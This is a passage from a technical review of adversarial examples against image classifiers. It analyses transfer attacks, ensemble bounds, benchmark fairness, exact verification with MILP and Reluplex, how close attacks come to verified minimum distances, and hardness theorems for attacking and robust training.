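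| L∞ adversarial training | 77.7% | 68.7% | 81.1% | 73.3% | 62.0% |

The L∞-trained surrogate is slightly worse than the ordinary one against DenseNet-121 and VGG-19, but far better against Inception v3, ViT and a network trained in the same way. Differences in gradient similarity could explain why the benefit depends on the unseen model, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure the gradients.

They compared their surrogates' accuracy, interpretability and output similarity to DenseNet-121, and report a clear negative correlation between each of these and transfer. The correlation is less clear than they suggest. The ordinary surrogate and two modified ones, SGM and LinBP, had identical values for all these properties, but their success rates were 79.6%, 90.3% and 98.1%. The modifications change how the gradient passes through skip connections and ReLU units. Their advantage must come from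 something the measured properties don't capture.

A more basic limitation of these bounds is that they do little to explain why one attack transfers better than another. Curvature and gradient similarity depend on the pair of models and are the same for every attack. In the bound from *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, the attack enters through its chance of fooling the surrogate. That would favour iterative FGSM, which fools ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, over FGSM, at 49.2%, yet FGSM transfers better. This doesn't contradict the bound, because a lower bound doesn't predict the actual success rate, but the bound can't explain why FGSM transfers better.

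### Several surrogates

If overfitting to one surrogate is the problem, attacking several at once should help. Let P(δ) be the average loss over all the models the attacker might face, E(δ) the average over N surrogates, and D the largest gap between P and E for any allowed perturbation. If δ̂ maximises E and δ\* maximises P, then

P(δ\*) − P(δ̂) ≤ 2D

because exchanging P for E costs at most D at each of the two perturbations. The left-hand side is what *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* calls the transferability error.

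The bound is useful only if D is small. For one perturbation chosen in advance, the share of four random models that it fools has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points, which falls as 1/√N with the number of models N. An attack increases the error by choosing the perturbation that does best on those particular surrogates, so D has to cover every perturbation at once. The 2024 paper analyses the gap using the diversity of the ensemble and a version of Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of how well a set of functions can fit random noise.

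This statistical argument assumes that the surrogates and the unseen model are random draws from the same population, but attackers usually use whichever networks are available. In the 2026 benchmark, the ensemble consisted of four convolutional networks, while some of the unseen models were vision transformers, which have a different architecture. Using all four networks instead of ResNet-50 alone raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 14.5% to 32.2% on the transformer ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% on another transformer, Swin. On an adversarially trained defence, the rate rose only from 40.6% to 43.4%, because four similar networks provide little information about a model trained in a very different way.

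Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that attacks which adjust the surrogates' weights or control differences between their gradients outperform a simple average, but their table doesn't support this. The simple average scored 66.8% over all models, and the four attacks they cite scored 67.1%, 66.2%, 65.3% and 59.7%. Only MBA clearly improved on the simple average, reaching 74.1% by sampling many versions of the surrogate from an approximate Bayesian posterior, a distribution over plausible parameter values.

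### Comparisons under equal settings

These theories all try to explain why certain attacks transfer better, so they depend on which reported improvements are real. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) described problems with how researchers assessed transfer. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) later put more than 30 methods into one benchmark. Zhao and colleagues judged that only half of the comparisons in earlier papers were fair.

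Zhao and colleagues' clearest case concerns attacks that transform the image before computing each gradient. VT used 20 copies with random noise per step, while the older DI used one randomly resized copy. With Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the unseen model, VT succeeded on 68.62% of images and DI on 65.38%. When Zhao and colleagues gave DI 20 copies too, its success rate rose to 76.46%.

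They then compared five such attacks with five copies and 50 steps each. The momentum attacks, MI and PI, used ten steps because their transfer stopped improving or got worse after that. The surrogate was ResNet-50.

| Attack | Main idea | DenseNet-121 | Inception v3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Baseline | 79.6% | 43.6% | 21.2% |
| MI | Momentum | 85.7% | 55.8% | 31.4% |
| PI | Momentum with a look ahead | 92.1% | 66.0% | 33.3% |
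| DI (2019) | Resizing and padding | 99.0% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI (2019) | Shifting | 96.9% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
| SI (2020) | Scaling pixel values | 93.8% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT (2021) | Adding noise | 95.4% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix (2021) | Mixing in another image | 86.7% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

Momentum and image transformations both clearly beat the baseline. However, the results contradict the claim of steady progress since DI. DI dates from 2019, making it the earliest of the five or tied for earliest, yet it beat all the later ones here. Zhao and colleagues say that DI and TI always do best. This is true of DI in the table, but VT beats TI on Inception v3 and ViT.

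In the 2026 benchmark the order is reversed, with Admix averaging 56.6% and DI 49.6%. This is probably because the benchmark used each attack's usual number of copies. DEM, which extends DI by averaging over several resized images, reached 68.1%. Ten of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VT did worse than VT combined with momentum. One of these, AdaMSI-FGM, replaces the sign to fix the convergence problems of momentum attacks. It averaged 39.9%, barely above MI-FGSM's 38.3%, so better convergence didn't bring much better transfer.

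Even the baseline success rate depends heavily on the set-up. PGD transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception v3 on 43.6% of images in one benchmark, while iterative FGSM with the same perturbation budget did so on 17.7% in the other. The two teams used different images, and Zhao and colleagues kept only those that their ordinary convolutional models classified correctly. Momentum even had opposite effects against NRP, a defence that cleans the image with a separate network. It cut the success rate from 78.9% to 49.4% in Zhao and colleagues' tests but raised it from 42.3% to 58.5% in the 2026 benchmark.

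Zhao and colleagues could test only 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial system whose design is secret. PGD changed the top label on 55 images, and the seven other attacks in the table each changed it on 59 to 67. The standard error is about five images, so these results are too imprecise to rank the seven. Some attacks that train a separate network to generate perturbations did much better, changing the label on up to 94 images, but they also altered the images more visibly.

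DI's success is hard to explain by smoothing of the surrogate's loss alone. Averaging over random noise, as VT does, smooths the loss directly, but resizing works better with the same number of copies. The ensemble explanation fits this result better. A transformation T turns the surrogate f into a slightly different classifier, f(T(x)), so averaging over random transformations resembles attacking several models at once. Resizing may produce more varied models than noise does.

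Zhao and colleagues looked for evidence of this by measuring how much each transformation changes the logit of the top class. DI had the largest value, 0.23, and TI the next largest, 0.0017. But VT transferred better than SI to every model in the table, even though SI's value was about four times as large. A change in one logit is also a poor measure of how different two models are, because it doesn't show whether their gradients differ. Comparing the gradients of f(T(x)) with those of real unseen models would be a better test.

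OPS, the strongest attack in the 2026 benchmark, combines random transformations with random perturbations of the image. This combination reached 90.6% on ViT and averaged 91.2% over all 13 models. The transformations could work by imitating an ensemble and the perturbations by favouring flat peaks, but the benchmark doesn't test them separately, so the results don't help to separate these explanations.

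## True optima, hardness and the limits of a general proof

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no adversarial example exists within a given budget. It can put an upper limit on how many adversarial examples a set of attacks all missed, which comparing the attacks with each other can't do. Suppose a model classifies 1,000 images correctly, an attack breaks 300 of them, and a verifier proves that 650 are robust. The attack shows that robust accuracy is at most 70%, and the verifier shows that it is at least 65%. The attack can have missed at most the 50 images that remain undecided. If the verifier had proved 700 images robust, we would know that the attack had missed none.

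We can also bound the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error. A successful attack gives an upper bound, and a verifier can give a lower bound by proving that no error exists within some smaller distance. We can rank two attacks without knowing the true minimum, but we can measure how far each is from it only when the two bounds are equal.

### Exact search on a ReLU network

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which side of its threshold each unit is on. An exact search covers all these cases, ruling out most of them in groups.

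Take a classifier with one pixel, p, which starts at 0.6 and may change by up to 0.2. It computes v = 10p − 5, which therefore lies between −1 and 3, and passes it to two ReLU units:

h = max(v, 0) and k = max(v − 1, 0)

The lead of the correct class is 1.2 − h + k. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, describe a unit like h with four linear constraints and a switch a, which must be 0 or 1:

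h ≥ 0, h ≥ v, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ v − l(1 − a)

Here l and u are the lower and upper limits on v, −1 and 3 in this example. The two values of a reproduce the two halves of the ReLU exactly. If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h to be 0, and the second requires v ≤ 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal v, and the first requires v ≥ 0.

The solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. With v = 1 and a = 0.5, the constraints now allow h = 1.5, although the real unit would output 1. The lead would then be −0.3, so the solver can't yet rule out an error. It therefore splits the problem in two:

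- With a = 0, h is 0 and the lead is at least 1.2.
- With a = 1, h equals v and the lead is 1.2 − v + k, which never falls below 0.2.

Neither case contains an error, so the classifier is robust on this image. The solver didn't need to split k because the constraints k ≥ 0 and k ≥ v − 1 were enough.

Tjeng and colleagues call a unit stable if its input can't change sign within the budget, and a stable unit needs no switch. With m unstable units there can be up to 2ᵐ cases, so Tjeng and colleagues put much of their effort into finding tight bounds l and u.

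Satisfiability solvers handle the same cases differently. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues extended the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear constraints, to ReLU units. Their solver can let a unit's input and output temporarily violate the ReLU rule, for example with v = 1 and h = 1.5, and then correct them. It splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that splitting is often unnecessary. To find the shortest perturbation, we can run such a solver at different budgets, each time halving the range that contains the minimum.

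### Attacks compared with true minimum distances

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017), Carlini, Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to look for shorter perturbations than the Carlini and Wagner attack had found. Their MNIST network had three layers of 24 units, about 20,000 weights and 97% accuracy. They took ten images and targeted all nine wrong digits for each. They also tested a copy of the network trained on adversarial examples.

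| Training | Norm | Searches finished | Attack's mean distance | True mean distance | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarial | L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | L1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarial | L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The distances are averages over the finished searches only. On the ordinary network in L∞, the attack's average distance on the 52 unfinished cases was about 0.078, nearly twice the average on the finished ones. The 11.6% gap therefore applies to the cases with nearby adversarial examples, and the gap on the others could be larger or smaller.

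In many cases the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance the attack found. Carlini and colleagues traced this to local minima. Gradient descent reached the true optimum if they first moved the image slightly towards it, but random first steps hardly helped. They read the small average gap as support for Mądry and colleagues' claim that first-order attacks are universal. Their experiment shows more narrowly that gradients can lead to the optimum from the right starting point, but that the attack has no good way to find that point.

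Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, made a much larger comparison, using more than 2,200 images and nine small networks for each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. They computed exact L∞ distances with Tjeng and colleagues' solver, which took about 45,000 processor-core hours including test runs. They also report each attack separately on MNIST, so we can rank the attacks there by how close they come to the exact distances.

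| Attack on MNIST | Average excess over the true distance |
|---|---|
| Iterative FGSM | 10.9% |
| PGD | 11.0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% |
| Brendel and Bethge | 18.5% |
| DeepFool | 21.6% |
| FGSM | 44.4% |
| Best result for each image | 4.1% |

The last row combines these six attacks with random noise. Its excess is less than half that of any single attack, so the attacks must fall short on different images. On CIFAR-10 the combined excess was 2.2%, compared with 6.1% for DeepFool. The same attacks did slightly better on CIFAR-10, at 2.0%, with faster settings that used far fewer steps.

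For all six architectures, the combined excess was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training. On one CIFAR-10 architecture, for example, it rose from 1.6% to 4.4%. This fits the suggestion that attacks need more precision on adversarially trained networks. Carlini and colleagues saw no such difference, but they could compare only 35 cases.

These networks were very small, with 1,922 to 79,510 parameters, and none of the CIFAR-10 networks classified more than 56% of unaltered images correctly. Marro and Lombardi also left out images for which the solver couldn't prove that it had found the minimum. These made up 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images on average, but 44% on one network.

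### PGD compared with true robust accuracy

Tjeng and colleagues compared PGD with exact search by a solver at fixed L∞ budgets, limiting the solver to 20 minutes per image. The adversarial examples it found give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the images it proved robust give a lower bound. The table shows their error rates converted to robust accuracy.

| Network | ReLU units | ε | Upper bound, PGD | Upper bound, solver | Lower bound, solver |
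|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% | 74.2% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 4,804 | 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 500 | 0.1 | 88.5% | 85.6% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 107,496 | 8/255 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 22.4% |

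The first four rows are separate networks, each trained for its own budget. Their upper and lower bounds are equal, so we know exactly how much PGD missed, from 0.3 points at the smallest budget to nearly ten points at the largest. PGD almost always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the image, and often failed when it was only just inside the budget. Tjeng and colleagues explain that PGD needs to start at a point from which the gradient leads to an error, and that fewer such points exist when the errors lie near the edge of the budget. They used one random start per image, so more starts would probably have closed part of the gap.

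The number of units in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. The solver nearly determined the ResNet's robust accuracy but left a gap of 16 points on a network with 500 units. On average, 298 of those 500 units were unstable, compared with 1,906 of the ResNet's 107,496. The ResNet had been trained for provable robustness and classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly. The measured gaps therefore come mostly from networks that are tiny or unusually easy to verify.

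### Where the bounds still don't meet

Incomplete verifiers save time by giving up on an exact answer. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, replaced each unstable unit with two straight lines, one above the ReLU and one below:

u·v/(u − l) ≤ max(v, 0) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l)

In the one-pixel example, the upper line at v = 1 is again 1.5. The method carries such bounds through the layers and takes seconds where exact search takes hours, but the errors build up. On a two-layer MNIST network, the certified L∞ distance was 0.031, the true minimum was 0.078 and the best attack's distance was 0.081, so almost all of the gap between the certificate and the attack came from the verifier. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the certified distance was 0.0013 and the attack's was 0.022, about 16 times as large. We can't tell from these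 two figures whether the attack was nearly optimal or very poor.

Newer verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, compares them on equal-cost hardware. The 2025 edition had eight teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, eleven teams entered 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN came first (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). α,β-CROWN tightens its linear bounds by gradient ascent on a graphics processor and splits units when the bounds aren't enough.

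The 2026 benchmarks include a VGG-16 and vision transformers, so verifiers now attempt much larger networks than in 2017. Their inclusion doesn't show that verifiers can settle robustness for such networks at the usual budgets, because whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its inputs, perturbation limits and time limits, and a tool that runs out of time scores zero. The score counts settled cases, so it doesn't measure how close any attack came to the minimum.

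Rounding makes even a verified optimum slightly uncertain. Many verifiers reason about exact numbers, but the network runs in finite precision. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the limits by a tiny amount, so one tool could prove a network robust while another earned points for a counterexample in the same case. The 2026 rules require the altered input to respect its limits exactly. If the outputs miss their conditions by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still earns its points, but the judges can't use its answer to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results extremely close to the decision boundary can still change with the details of the computation.

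### What the hardness theorems prove

Better software probably can't make exact search fast in every case. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP-complete problems are the hardest in this class. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem.

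Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying linear properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi proved that deciding whether an attack exists is also NP-complete. In this problem, we are given a ReLU classifier f, an input x and a budget ε, and must decide whether some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε has f(x′) ≠ f(x). They assume that every input takes a fixed number of bits, as digital images do. The result also holds for targeted attacks and for other norms, including L1 and L2.

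The proof relies on the fact that ReLU units can do logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then

not a = 1 − a

a and b = max(a + b − 1, 0)

a or b = 1 − max(1 − a − b, 0)

A network can therefore compute any logical formula and change its label only when the formula is true. An attack that found an adversarial example whenever one existed would also determine whether the formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem. The full proof must also handle pixel values between 0 and 1.

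An approximate answer can be just as hard to guarantee. Weng and colleagues consider a ReLU network F with n neurons and an input x with F(x) ≤ 0, and ask for the smallest L1 distance from x at which F becomes positive. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this distance within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n, where o(1) vanishes as n grows. The theorem applies only to L1. They state it for lower bounds on the distance, but it also covers attacks that guarantee an approximation factor, because dividing the distance an attack finds by that factor would give such a lower bound.

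An attacker has to decide whether any perturbation changes the label, while someone training a robust network has to decide whether parameters exist for which none does. Marro and Lombardi's main theorem is that the training problem is complete for Σ₂ᴾ, the class of problems that a nondeterministic computer could solve in polynomial time if it could get instant answers to NP problems. Most researchers believe that this class is strictly harder than NP. The theorem needs a rule for which parameters are acceptable, because otherwise a network that always gives the same label would count as a solution. The formula is printed as "if the parameters are acceptable, the network is robust", which any unacceptable parameters would satisfy, so it must mean that the parameters are acceptable and the network is robust.

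Marro and Lombardi offer this asymmetry as a reason why attackers keep breaking published defences, but it is only part of the reason, because many of those defences failed after their inventors had tested them with badly chosen attacks. The asymmetry disappears if the defence acts when the model is used. For example, a system could run an exact attack on every input and reject the input if an adversarial example lies within ε. An attacker who moves x to a misclassified x′ within ε then always fails, because x is itself an adversarial example for x′. Attacking with a larger budget is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. However, the system must solve an NP-hard problem for every input, and it rejects every genuine input close to a boundary.

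These theorems don't show that any one attack is stronger than another. FGSM and PGD both run in polynomial time, so if P ≠ NP, both must fail on some networks. Yet on MNIST, FGSM's excess distance was four times PGD's. The proofs also use networks built from logical formulas or similar puzzles, which may be very different from networks trained on photographs.

### A pocket that only one attack finds

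No theorem could rank most pairs of attacks on every model. Suppose a model has no adversarial example within the budget, and two deterministic attacks, A and B, each query at least one point that the other doesn't. If we change the model so that it misclassifies a tiny pocket around a point that only A queries, B still gets the same outputs and gradients, so it follows the same path and fails. A follows its old path until it reaches the pocket, where it succeeds. If we instead put the pocket around a point that only B queries, B succeeds and A fails.

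For example, let a single pixel x start at 0.5 with a budget of 0.1, and let the correct class lead by 1 − x. Both attacks are PGD from the unaltered image. A takes steps of 0.04 and queries 0.5, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.6. B takes steps of 0.05 and queries 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6. We then add this to the wrong class's logit:

max(1 − |x − 0.54|/0.005, 0)

The lead drops from 0.46 to −0.54 at 0.54 and doesn't change outside the range from 0.535 to 0.545. Only A finds the error, but if 0.54 is replaced with 0.55 in the formula, only B does.

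A ReLU network can contain such a pocket, because |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0). For an image with n pixel values, we replace |x − 0.54| with the L1 distance from the chosen point, which takes 2n + 1 extra units. The pocket must be small enough to miss every other queried point, and the added logit must exceed the lead at the pocket's centre. Therefore, no theorem about all ReLU networks can rank one attack above the other.

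The argument fails if A queries every point that B does and keeps the best one. A longer run of B can do this, and so can an ensemble that includes B. With random starting points, the argument still holds in a weaker form. An attack with random starts would rarely hit a tiny pocket, but if we put the pocket in a region that A visits more often than B, A will succeed slightly more often.

### Which restrictions are realistic

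A theorem that one attack is stronger therefore has to exclude some models. The simplest restriction limits how fast the lead can change. If the lead changes by at most K per unit of distance, a query that finds a lead of m rules out any error within a distance of m/K. This excludes the pocket above, where the lead changes about 200 times as fast as the pixel. But the restriction hardly helps to rank attacks on images. Even if each query ruled out a cube half as wide as the L∞ budget, covering the budget for a CIFAR-10 image would take 2³⁰⁷² queries, so two attacks could still search entirely different regions. The limits we can compute may also be very loose. For a three-layer MNIST network, Weng and colleagues certified an L∞ distance of 0.00007 by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices, while the best attack needed a distance of 0.148.

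Limiting the curvature produces a ranking of attacks, as the Taylor bound for single steps showed. However, a limit tight enough to be useful is realistic for some adversarially trained networks but not for many ordinary ones.

We can check each image separately for unstable units, which are those that can switch within the budget. If there are none, the logits are exactly linear within the budget, and MultiTargeted is guaranteed to find an error if one exists. On the MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues trained for ε = 0.1, an average of 121 of the 4,804 units were unstable, and the solver settled more than 95% of the images without splitting any units. A network of the same design trained on PGD examples had 546 unstable units, so whether the condition holds depends heavily on training. Nearly meeting the condition may not be enough. The network trained for ε = 0.4 had only 173 unstable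 units on average, yet PGD overestimated its robust accuracy by almost ten points.

It is more realistic to try to prove that one attack beats another on average over the networks that a particular training method produces. The theorems about random weights are average-case results of this kind, but they cover networks before training. The verified distances give some reason to hope that isolated pockets are rare after training. On the small CIFAR-10 networks, the distances found by the combined attacks were only about 2% above the minimum on the images for which the solver established it. If pockets close to the image were common, exact search would often have found much nearer errors. A proof would have to derive the rarity of these pockets from the training data and the learning algorithm. Marro and Lombardi chose worst-case analysis partly to avoid assumptions about these, and they describe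 average-case proofs in this setting as still very difficult except in very specific cases.
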